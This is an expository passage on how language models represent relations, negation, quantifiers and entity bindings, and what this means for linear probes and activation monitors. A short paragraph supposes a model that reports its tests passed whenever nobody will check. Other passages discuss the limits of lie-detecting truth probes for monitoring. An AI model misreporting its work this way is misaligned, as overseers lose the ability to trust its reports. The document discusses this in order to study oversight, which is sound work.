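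### Relations as linear maps in language models

Trained language models do seem to contain something like a matrix for a relation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, study facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". They take the activation s of the subject's last token at an intermediate layer, and the final activation o from which the model predicts "trumpet". Everything between the two is a complicated nonlinear function, but they approximate it by

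o ≈ βWs + b

W is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how o changes when s changes slightly, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The constant b comes from the same examples, and β is a number above 1 that corrects a tendency to underestimate the change in o. Unlike an adjective matrix, which is fitted by regression, W is derived from the network's own computation.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They measured faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the formula predicts the same next token as the full model. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations, but the method failed on others. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The researchers suggest that the range of possible names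 is too large for a single layer to encode linearly.

The formula also predicts how to edit an activation. To make GPT-J name the guitar as Miles Davis's instrument, one adds W⁺(o′ − o) to s, where o′ is the final activation for a guitarist such as Cat Stevens and W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. For almost all relations, the success rate of such edits was higher than the faithfulness score.

The formula may be useful for oversight. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the sentence again. GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time. When they applied the formula to the activation at "England", the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%.

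### What the relation matrices compute

Later work makes it doubtful that a language model has a function for "capital of" in the way that DisCoCat has one for "deceives".

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps were interchangeable. For example, the maps for the typical gender of an occupation, of a university degree and of a personal characteristic all scored around 0.65 on one another's subjects. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than representing specific relations.

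That helps to explain why the maps can be compressed. For GPT-J, one matrix has more than 16 million entries, and 47 of them have about 788 million. Christ and colleagues replaced all 47 with a network of small tensors that had under a million parameters and was more faithful than the original maps. The network represents each relation as a vector, and one shared tensor of order 3 combines that vector with the subject to give the object. Sharing a tensor might also have helped with the rare verbs that DisCoCat could not handle, but the network produced good maps for unseen relations only if they were very close to ones in its training set. Arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" were the exception, and the network reached 96% on unseen ones.

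In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) ask why the linear formula works for some relations and not others. In OLMo-3-7B, it agrees with the model on 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. The researchers used the neutral prompt "… is known for", which names no relation, to measure how readily a subject's activation leads the model to an answer. Across 28 relations, this measure correlated at 0.74 with faithfulness, the formula's rate of agreement with the model. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. The formula's success therefore seems to depend largely on what the subject's activation already contains.

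For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they also combined the constant b from the "capital" formula with the term βWs from the "largest city" formula. This combination gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original "capital" formula did. The constant alone gave none. In these cases, b determined which relation the answer belonged to, and Ws supplied information about the country.

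If that holds generally, the formula is closer to As + bᵣ, with one matrix A for all subjects and a different vector bᵣ for each relation r. This is the earlier scheme with one matrix per position, in which the relation is an argument rather than a function. But Rohweder and colleagues mixed only closely related relations, two about cities and two about athletes' sports. Christ and colleagues always exchanged W and b together, so their results cannot show whether W or b makes maps for unrelated properties fail on each other's subjects.

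Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, use a linear probe instead of the Jacobian. They train the probe to predict, from the activation for a text alone, the probabilities the model would give to each answer if it also received a question about the text. For the tense of a sentence, the probe's predictions matched Llama-3.1-8B's closely and Gemma-2-2B's much less well. Results also varied with the layer and the wording of the question. Whether a relation is linear can therefore depend on the model and on how the question is phrased.

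All these relations take one argument, and most of them concern facts or properties that the model can look up once it has read the subject. The answer to "Who is the model deceiving?" also depends on the other participants in the text. A good linear map from France to Paris is therefore no evidence that a network uses a linear map to handle such a question.

### Functions that live in the weights

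If a network used a separate matrix of 16 million entries for every adjective and verb, an activation of 4,096 entries would be too small to hold even one of them. The activation can hold a short vector that selects a function, as in Christ and colleagues' compressed network, but the shared tensor needed to apply that function has to be in the weights, which stay the same for every input.

Attention heads are the most obvious candidates. Each head selects tokens to read from and applies its own fixed matrix to them, so it acts as a function that selects its own argument. Hernandez and colleagues cite evidence that certain heads specialise in reading certain relations. Rohweder and colleagues summarise an account of factual recall in which feed-forward layers first add many attributes to the subject's activation, and attention heads later extract the one needed to complete the prompt. However,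 there are far too few heads for each word to have its own. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so heads would have to implement functions that many words share.

A dictionary trained on activations can miss such functions. A sparse autoencoder might have one entry for France, one for questions about capitals and one for Paris. None of these is the map from France to Paris, so someone who read only the entries could not tell that the network would answer "Paris" instead of "Lyon". To find the map, one has to measure how the output changes with the input, for example by computing the Jacobian, or examine the weights.

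This limits what activations can reveal about a model before it acts. Suppose a model has learned to report that its tests passed whenever nobody will check them. On a text about gardening, its activations may contain no trace of this rule. When the rule applies, its inputs and its result should appear in the activations. A monitor therefore has a chance to catch the rule if it runs at that moment, but not if it only inspects activations from ordinary texts.

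### Diagrams of whole models

Researchers have also applied category theory to interpretability. DisCoCat's cancellations can be drawn as string diagrams, in which boxes are processes and wires carry information between them. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) uses the same notation for AI models in general, including decision trees, neural networks, causal models and a simplified transformer. The diagram specifies a model's parts and connections, and a separate step assigns a concrete calculation to each part, much as DisCoCat separates grammar from word tensors.

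*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) explains that the notation is attractive because redrawing a diagram by the permitted rules formally proves that the old and new versions behave identically. This could make claims about networks more precise. For example, someone who says that three attention heads together identify who is deceiving whom would have to specify the heads' inputs, their outputs, and which simpler process could replace them.

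A diagram of the architecture cannot supply that simpler process, though, because a transformer with random weights has the same boxes and wires as a trained one. In DisCoCat, the grammar doesn't specify the numbers in the verb's tensor, which have to be learned from a corpus. Similarly, a diagram of a transformer doesn't specify what each box does, so researchers have to find out through experiments on the trained network.

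## Negation, quantifiers and modifiers that change meaning

A corpus offers some evidence about the meanings of verbs and adjectives, but much less about words such as "not", "every" and "some". In *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives*, Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017) point out that "A dog was barking" and "No dog was barking" put "dog" in the same context. Vectors built by counting the contexts of "dog" and "no dog" would be nearly identical, although the sentences contradict each other. "Not" can go with almost any word, so its neighbours provide very little evidence of its meaning.

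Researchers could put off negation, quantifiers and modifiers that change meaning because the early tests hardly contained them. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh's test sentences, such as "table show result", don't have articles. Researchers who did work on logical words mostly defined the operations by hand. Kruszewski and colleagues describe one group that gave up on vectors for logical words and handled them with first-order logic, using vectors only for content words. A language model has no separate logic component to handle these words.

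### Where tensors stop

Grefenstette (2013), in *Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics*, shows that tensors can reproduce a good deal of logic. "True" is the vector (1, 0) and "false" is (0, 1). Each individual has its own entry, so a world with two dogs, Rex and Milo, and a cat, Tibbles, has

Rex = (1, 0, 0), Milo = (0, 1, 0), Tibbles = (0, 0, 1)

A predicate is a matrix that maps an individual's vector to a truth value. If both dogs bark and the cat doesn't, "barks" has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and multiplying it by Milo's vector gives (1, 0), which means true. A verb with two arguments is an order-3 tensor, as in DisCoCat. "Not" is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps true and false. "And", "or" and "if … then" are order-3 tensors that combine two truth values. These matrices and tensors cover predicate logic without quantifiers.

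The same tensors can take probabilities as input, but they combine claims as if they were independent. If a claim has probability 0.5, the tensor for "and" assigns a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the claim and its negation both being true. This is a contradiction, so its probability should be zero.

Quantifiers are harder. The natural vector for a set is the sum of its members, so the set of dogs is Rex + Milo = (1, 1, 0). Then

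barks(Rex) = (1, 0)

barks(Milo) = (1, 0)

barks(Rex + Milo) = (1, 0) + (1, 0) = (2, 0)

The result is (2, 0), twice the vector (1, 0) for "true", because the matrix counts the barking dogs. But "some dog barks" should have the same truth value whether one dog barks or two do. Applying another matrix cannot fix this, because its output for (2, 0) would always be twice its output for (1, 0).

Grefenstette's own proof uses the empty set, whose vector is zero. A linear map always sends the zero vector to the zero vector, but if nothing barks, "something barks" should be false, which is (0, 1). Letting the zero vector stand for "false", as a 2008 proposal did, would avoid this problem, but the map's output would still grow with the number of things that bark.

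Some methods avoid this limit, but they have drawbacks. Grefenstette compares the vectors for two sets by taking the smaller entry at each position. "Every dog barks" is true if doing this with the vectors for dogs and barkers gives back the vector for dogs. But this operation is not linear, and the method excludes nested quantifiers, as in "every dog chases some cat". Another method gives every possible set its own dimension, which works because a linear map can send each basis vector anywhere. This requires 2ⁿ dimensions for n individuals, or over a billion for 30. It also makes the vectors for {Rex} and {Rex, Milo} perpendicular, so they no longer show that the sets overlap.

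Trained networks have nonlinear steps, so nothing stops them from computing quantifiers. A single neuron can help turn a count n into a decision, because n − max(0, n − 1) is 0 when n is 0 and 1 for every larger whole number. The limit matters more to people who read activations with linear probes. A probe ends in a threshold, which can also turn a count into a yes or no. But suppose an activation records only which animals are dogs and, separately, which animals bark. For two animals, the entries are (Rex is a dog, Rex barks, Milo is a dog, Milo barks):

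"every dog barks" is true for (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

"every dog barks" is false for (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0)

Each pair adds up to (1, 1, 1, 1), so a linear probe's scores have the same total for the two true cases as for the two false ones. No choice of weights can put both true cases above a threshold and both false cases below it. A linear probe for "Some dog barks" fails on the same four vectors. This is the same problem as with the red cube and the blue sphere, and a probe that can multiply entries would solve it.

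### What "not red" should resemble

In logic, "not red" covers everything that isn't red, whatever kind of thing it is. *Towards logical negation for compositional distributional semantics* (2020) applies this idea in DisCoCat by representing words as matrices and negating a word by subtracting its matrix from the identity matrix. But in conversation, people who hear that a car is not red expect it to be some other colour.

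An early vector method came from document search. Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, defines "a NOT b" by removing from a whatever lies along b:

a NOT b = a − (⟨a, b⟩ / ⟨b, b⟩) b

The result is perpendicular to b. This suits a search engine, because it removes related words along with the unwanted one. Widdows reports up to 76% fewer synonyms and neighbours of the unwanted term than with standard methods that only exclude the word itself. But this kind of negation is too strict for ordinary language. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that someone who is Italian but not Roman still has a lot in common with Romans, such as speaking Italian.

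Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, divide a word's vector into a domain part and a value part. The word *red* shares its domain part with other colour words, and its value part distinguishes it from them. Negation leaves the domain part unchanged and multiplies the value part by −μ, where μ is between 0 and 1.

For a small example, let the entries be (colour, tool, value, value), with

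red = (1, 0, 1, 0), blue = (1, 0, −0.5, 0.87), screwdriver = (0, 1, 0, 0)

With μ = 0.5, "not red" is (1, 0, −0.5, 0). Here are the cosines with each word, where the first row uses the closest vector in the whole space perpendicular to red:

| | red | blue | screwdriver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything perpendicular to red | 0 | 0.97 | 1 |
| "colour NOT red" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "not red", domain kept | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0 |

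If "not red" means any vector perpendicular to the one for "red", "screwdriver" fits better than "blue" does. Widdows's operation avoids this only because someone supplies "colour" as the starting point. Hermann and colleagues' version needs no starting point, and its result keeps some similarity to "red", as it should, because red and "not red" are both colours.

Applying their negation twice multiplies the value by μ², so "not not red" is a weaker red, much as "not bad" is weaker than "good". This departure from logical negation is deliberate. They also show that a popular type of network from 2012 could not represent this kind of negation. That network gives every word a vector and a matrix and, in the simplified form they analyse, adds the matrices when it combines words. "Not" needs a matrix that inverts values, but that matrix becomes part of the phrase's matrix and also affects the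 next word, so a "not blue car" ends up not quite a car. To fix this, they give each word a number that controls how much its matrix contributes to the phrase's matrix.

This work was all theoretical, and Kruszewski and colleagues doubt that anyone could extract separate domain and value parts from a corpus on a large scale. They asked people to rate how plausible various continuations of a negation were. "This is not a dog, it is a wolf" sounds natural, while "This is not a dog, it is a screwdriver" does not. Simple similarity between the two nouns' vectors predicted the ratings almost as well as they thought possible, and more elaborate methods added little. The vector for "dog" can therefore be used to predict which alternatives "not a dog" suggests, but not to tell that the speaker has ruled out dogs.

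### Fake guns and pet fish

A red car belongs to both the set of red things and the set of cars, so formal semanticists call the modifier "red" intersective. "Fake" is not intersective, because a fake gun isn't a gun. Grefenstette's predicates for quantified sentences, like Gogioso's diagonal matrices, can only narrow down what they are applied to. If "fake" were one of these predicates, "fake gun" could only pick out some of the guns.

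"Fake" is closer to Hermann and colleagues' negation, since it keeps some of the noun's properties and reverses others, but which ones it reverses depends on the noun. A fake gun cannot fire, while a fake Rembrandt is a real painting by somebody else. A single matrix for "fake" would work only if the space stored all such properties in the same few directions. One could learn the matrix from a corpus, as Baroni and Zamparelli did for other adjectives, but "fake gun" probably appears more often in text about robberies and film sets than in text about whether the gun can fire.

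A pet fish is both a pet and a fish, but it is not typical of either. Suppose we count how often each word appears near "fur", "sea" and "bowl", and get pet = (8, 0, 1) and fish = (0, 8, 1). The sum is (8, 8, 2), which describes a furry animal that lives in the sea. The elementwise product is (0, 0, 1), which correctly picks out the bowl, but only because both words have a nonzero count for it. If activations were plain sums of concepts, they would misrepresent pet fish in the same way as the summed counts. A network can correct the sum in a later layer by adding a direction for what is special about pet fish. A sparse autoencoder's entry for "pet fish" would then reflect something real in the network rather than an artifact of the sparsity penalty.

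Someone building a monitor has to decide how it should handle both kinds of modifier. If a readout for "attack" responds to "simulated attack", that response may be correct or a false alarm, depending on the monitor's purpose.

### How language models process "not"

Current models make mistakes with negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and checked which of two answers each model preferred. The models were right 92% to 97% of the time without the negation, but only 45% to 58% of the time with it. Guessing would give 50%. Yet adding "not" shifted the preference in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, so the negation does affect the models, but other parts of the network outweigh it. When the researchers stopped later attention layers from attending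 to the rest of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%.

Zhou and colleagues traced how two of the models they studied process "not". Attention first copies it to the token of the negated word. Middle layers then produce a vector for the whole phrase, so that "not gas", for example, promotes solids and liquids. As in Hermann and colleagues' proposal, the negated phrase stays in the same domain as the word it negates. Zhou and colleagues also found that the models suppress the negated word itself, but to a lesser extent.

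Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had correctly answered the ordinary version of a question, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna, neither of which is its developer's strongest model. Within the Gemma 3 family, the rate fell with size, from 61% at 4 billion parameters to 53% at 12 billion and 37% at 27 billion. People rarely ask such questions, so the failure rate in ordinary text may be lower.

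When the models did change their answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. In Gemma 3 12B, negation changed the final token's activation in a similar direction across questions, with an average cosine of 0.85 to the mean change. Subtracting that direction restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. Hermann and colleagues concluded that "not" should be purely a function, with no vector of its own. In Gemma, "not" seems to be at least partly a fixed vector that later layers respond to by suppressing "Madrid" and promoting a default alternative such as "Paris".

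Yoon and colleagues consider this mechanism fragile because the network only suppresses the original answer, rather than using it to work out what to exclude. This suppression failed more often when the model had been more confident.

### Truth probes on negated statements

Probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones can also fail on negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks on activations from LLaMA 30b. These probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, which were not in the training data, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

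That accuracy is worse than chance, so the probes' errors were systematic. A probe that ignored "not" altogether would get a negated statement right exactly when it got the original wrong, about 18% of the time. These probes scored between that and chance. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. In their model, the activation for a statement is

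a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G marks truth in general, while t_P marks truth in a way that flips with negation. Another way to put it is that τp is +1 exactly when the statement would be true without its "not". The activation would then hold two truth values, one for the whole sentence and one for the claim inside it.

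True and false affirmative statements differ along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. If a probe simply learns the direction t_G + t_P from affirmative statements, its success on negated ones depends on

⟨t_G + t_P, t_G − t_P⟩ = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

A truth probe trained only on affirmative statements works on negated ones if t_G, the general truth direction, is longer than t_P, the direction that reverses under negation. It does no better than chance if the two are equally long, and it mistakes true statements for false ones and vice versa if t_P is longer. To avoid these failures, Bürger and colleagues train on both affirmative and negated statements and estimate the two directions separately. *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios, where ordinary logistic regression reached 79%. Bürger and colleagues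 acknowledge that t_G may itself be a combination of other features.

Later work suggests that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. On negated statements, AUROC was close to zero in layers 4 to 10, meaning the probes had the answers almost perfectly reversed, but probes in the middle layers worked well. This fits the formula, because t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth at layer 7, while t_G explained about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P.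 Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of processing, not a universal property. Perhaps the network evaluates the claim first and applies "not" afterwards.

More capable models also do better. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. But they counted any AUROC above chance (0.5) as success, which is a very lenient standard. For Llama-3.1-8B they also used layer 12, where t_G and t_P are about equally strong, so a later layer might have given a better result.

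A larger model and suitable training data together have largely removed the original failure. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted Bürger and colleagues' method to Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and translations along with their negations. The resulting probe separated true from false perfectly among both the affirmative and the negated statements. On 200 other statements, tested in 15 models, the median AUROC was 0.96, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe detected a median of only 50% of the cases it should have. If a monitor with those rates checked 10,000 statements, 100 of them lies, it would catch 50 lies and raise 99 false alarms.

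Quantified statements remain difficult. Poulis and colleagues also tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". To judge one, a model has to match each city with its country and then count. Probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to these sentences. A probe trained on a version with two cities, where checking each fact separately is enough, scored only 0.57 on the version with five, and even a probe trained on five-city sentences reached 0.82. The difficulty began with lists of three. The four models tested had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so a larger one might count well enough for a linear probe to read the answer.

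## Binding by reference across tokens

Tensor products and vector-symbolic architectures pack a whole structure into one vector. A transformer can instead spread the structure across tokens, because it keeps an activation for every token and its attention heads can read the earlier ones. It can leave "model" and "user" at their own tokens and add a mark to each that shows what it belongs with. Wattenberg and Viégas treat such references as a third kind of binding, besides matrices and tensors, and compare them to software pointers, which give an item's location, and identifiers, which are labels that two linked records share.

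### Discourse referents and synchronous firing

Formal semanticists needed something similar for texts such as "A model deceived a user. It apologised." In standard logic, the first sentence says that there are an x and a y such that x is a model, y is a user and x deceived y. The variables have no meaning beyond that sentence, so "it" has nothing to refer to. Hans Kamp in 1981 and Irene Heim in 1982 independently proposed that "a model" introduces a discourse referent, a placeholder that stays available to later sentences. In Kamp's version, discourse representation theory, the text becomes

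[x, y: model(x), user(y), deceived(x, y), apologised(x)]

The letters only mark which conditions share a variable, so replacing x with z throughout would change nothing.

Also in 1981, the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg suggested that the brain uses timing as such a mark, with neurons for the features of one object firing at the same moments. Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde built a model of reasoning on this idea in 1993. To represent "the model deceives the user", the cells for "model" and "deceiver" fire together in one part of a repeating cycle, and the cells for "user" and "deceived" fire together in another. A cycle can hold only a few entities because their firing times must be distinguishable. For example, a 30-millisecond cycle can hold six if firings must be 5 milliseconds apart. Shastri and Ajjanagadde put the realistic limit at about ten or fewer. The limit applies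 to entities rather than facts, because any number of roles can fire in step with the same entity.

### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found marks of this kind in language models. Their main task uses short texts which say, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in that of Thailand, and then ask for the city where one of them lives. They propose that the network gives each pair a binding identifier and simply adds it to the activations of both members:

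activation at a name = f(name) + b(k)

activation at a country = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The vectors b(k) and c(k) need not be equal, as long as the network can match one to the other.

Nobody can observe c(0) or c(1) separately, but their difference is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations of many second countries and subtracted the average for first countries, so that the countries' own contributions cancelled. Adding this difference to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should swap the two identifiers, and the network should then place Alice in Bangkok. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-30b when answers are marked by the original text:

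| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' identifiers | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' identifiers | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Same edits with random vectors of equal length | 97–98% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing because the two edits cancel. If they merely damaged the activations, making both would do more harm than making one.

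The identifier could simply have been the token's position in the text. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by altering the position codes that attention uses, so that the activations moved past each other, and the answers hardly changed. They also found that new identifiers made by combining old ones usually worked, but the network mixed up identifiers that lay close together, and accuracy fell towards 50%. Identifiers also carried over between tasks. On a version with three people, where guessing gives 33%, the task's own identifiers gave 88% accuracy, those from a task about fruits 80%, and those from one about coloured shapes 71%. Identifiers from a task with short biographies reached only 47%. All sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models used the mechanism, although one question-answering task involved a different one.

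It may seem odd that addition works here, since adding up a sentence's word vectors loses who did what. It works because the tokens stay apart. Adding the four activations together gives

f(Alice) + f(Bob) + g(France) + g(Thailand) + b(0) + b(1) + c(0) + c(1)

and the sum would be the same if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. A probe that first averages activations over a passage would therefore lose this kind of binding, apart from whatever the network has also copied from token to token.

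### Lookbacks

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a network uses such marks to answer a question about a story. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The network marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind, using what Prakash and colleagues call ordering IDs.

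A lookback uses two copies of the same mark. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside some information worth retrieving, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, answering the question takes two lookbacks:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and objects carry their ordering IDs.
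2. In layers 33 to 38, the "coffee" token holds copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup, as an address, and its own ID, "second drink", as the payload.
3. The question's last token receives the IDs for Carla and the cup as pointers. The match brings back "second drink".
4. "Second drink" then serves as a pointer itself, and between layers 52 and 56 it brings back the word "coffee".

So there should be a stretch of layers in which the last token refers to the answer without containing it. To test this, the team copied in the last token's activation from another story, which introduced Carla first and gave her tea. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", the first drink in the original story, which was wrong for both stories. When they did it after layer 56, the answer was "tea" in all 80 cases.

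Some stories also stated whether one character could see the other's actions. The network used another lookback for this, from the question to the sentence about who could see whom. In layers 24 to 31, editing the activations of either that sentence or the question alone had no effect. Editing both together changed the answer, presumably because the pointer and the address matched again. This is another reason not to conclude much from a failed edit at a single token.

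### Position, word or pointer

These stories have only two characters, so "first" and "second" are enough to tell them apart. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that order alone no longer explains the answers. They distinguish three mechanisms. The positional mechanism retrieves whatever is in the nth group. The lexical mechanism retrieves the answer from the group that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer directly to the answer's token.

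The third is indirect because attention only reads backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the "Tim" token cannot hold a copy of "tea", which comes later, so searching for a token marked "tea" to answer "Who loves tea?" would not find "Tim". Instead, the "tea" token stores a pointer to "Tim", which the model retrieves when it processes the question.

To separate the mechanisms, the team used pairs of texts like these, in which each group says what one person loves:

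| Text | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann: ale | Joe: jam | Pete: pie | Tim: tea | What does Tim love? |
| Counterfactual | Joe: ale | Ann: pie | Pete: jam | Tim: tea | What does Ann love? |

They copied the last token's activation from the counterfactual into the original, at the last layer before the network retrieves the answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different word:

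| Mechanism | What the copied activation refers to | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group | jam |
| Lexical | the group with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the token "pie" | pie |
| None (the edit has no effect) | – | tea |

"Pie" is also the counterfactual's correct answer, so the edit might have copied the answer itself. The team therefore changed the counterfactual so that Ann loved cod, which the original never mentions. The network did not output "cod" when they made the edit at the same layer, but it did when they made it one layer later. At the earlier layer, the activation evidently held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original text.

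With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined almost every answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list, but only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers in the middle came from groups near the right position, as if the network encoded position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for much of the rest. The lexical mechanism was stronger when the question asked for the last item in a group, and the reflexive mechanism when it asked for the first. All nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, showed this pattern on two tasks. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B also showed it on the other eight tasks.

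Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in one formula. If the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups p, l and r, the score of group i is

score(i) = w × N(i; p, σₚ²) + (u_l if i = l) + (v_r if i = r)

N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σₚ depends on the position, and w, u and v are fitted weights. For Gemma 2 2B on a task about musicians, the similarity between the formula's probabilities and the network's was 0.95, where 1 means identical. This score measures similarity rather than accuracy, and giving every group the same probability scores 0.50. Always choosing group p scores 0.44, so the older account alone does worse than assigning equal probabilities. The comparison uses averages over 150 edits for each combination of p, l and r, so it doesn't show whether all three mechanisms contribute to a single answer or different ones determine different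 answers.

Adding filler sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information about the first half of the list had nearly disappeared, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models often fail to use information in the middle of long texts.

### How the mixture varies between models

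How much a network relies on each of the three mechanisms depends on its design. In many models, every attention layer receives the same code for the distance between tokens. Some newer models vary the code between layers or omit it from some of them. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the experiment on 22 models and found that all 13 with a uniform code relied more on position than any of the other nine. Position accounted for 65% of the answers that one of the three mechanisms explained in Qwen2.5 72B, and 22% in Gemma 4 2B.

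They also compared three small models with the same training settings. In the first, every layer attended to the whole text and received the code. In the second, half of the layers attended only to the nearest 128 tokens. The third was like the second, except that the layers attending to the whole text received no code. The ratio of positional answers to the other two kinds was 0.30 in the first model, 0.40 in the second and 0.14 in the third, so the shift away from position came from removing the code, not from limiting how far the layers attended. A linear probe identified an item's place among 20 with 94.8%, 91.6% and 82.7% accuracy, respectively. Compared with the first model, the third was much better at returning several values from a long text (81% against 35% on one test) and worse at picking one key from several similar ones (57% against 85%). A reader built for one model's identifiers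 may therefore fail on a model with a different design, even if both models answer simple questions correctly.

Models that process images also seem to bind by reference. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, report that such models mark objects with spatial indices that don't depend on what the objects are, and that binding errors come from failures of these indices. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that the ordering information comes mainly from the image encoder and partly from the language model, and that amplifying this information corrects errors on natural images. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that training on images can also change how a model handles text, making binding less positional and more symbolic.

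The number of pairs a model can keep apart varies widely too. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave lists of people and their tasks to 29 open models with at most 12 billion parameters, and looked for the length at which recall fell more than halfway from its level for a single pair to chance. That length ranged from 3 to 24 pairs, with a median of 3 for older models and 16 for newer ones. Three models reached 24, the longest list tested, so their real limits may be higher. These models have no common limit, whereas synchronous firing would impose a similar limit on every brain with the same rhythm.

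### Bindings that the network works out only when asked

Facts can change partway through a text. In one example from Oh and Demberg (2026), *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and then the two swap contents. Activations at tokens before the swap cannot reflect it, because each depends only on the text up to that point. Oh and Demberg find that the network mostly doesn't write the new contents into the tokens of the swap sentence either. When asked about Box R, it exchanges R's identifier for S's and retrieves "sock" from its original place. In one Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

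An overseer who reads the activations before any question is asked would then find the old contents and a record of the swap, and have to work out the new contents separately. The same problem could arise if a text says that one AI agent has handed its access rights to another.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also describes the network as rereading a binding from its source when needed. In texts that gave colours to two objects, a probe at one object's token decoded that object's colours only slightly better than the other object's, and this advantage vanished within about 16 sentences of filler.

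A single token sometimes carries information about two entities. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters in a row. At the end of each sentence, a probe could read both the current character's trait and the previous character's, from almost unrelated directions. The network used this second copy of the previous character's trait to answer "Who came after Alice?" Editing that copy made no difference when the network had to name the tall character, but editing the tokens of the character's own description changed the answer.

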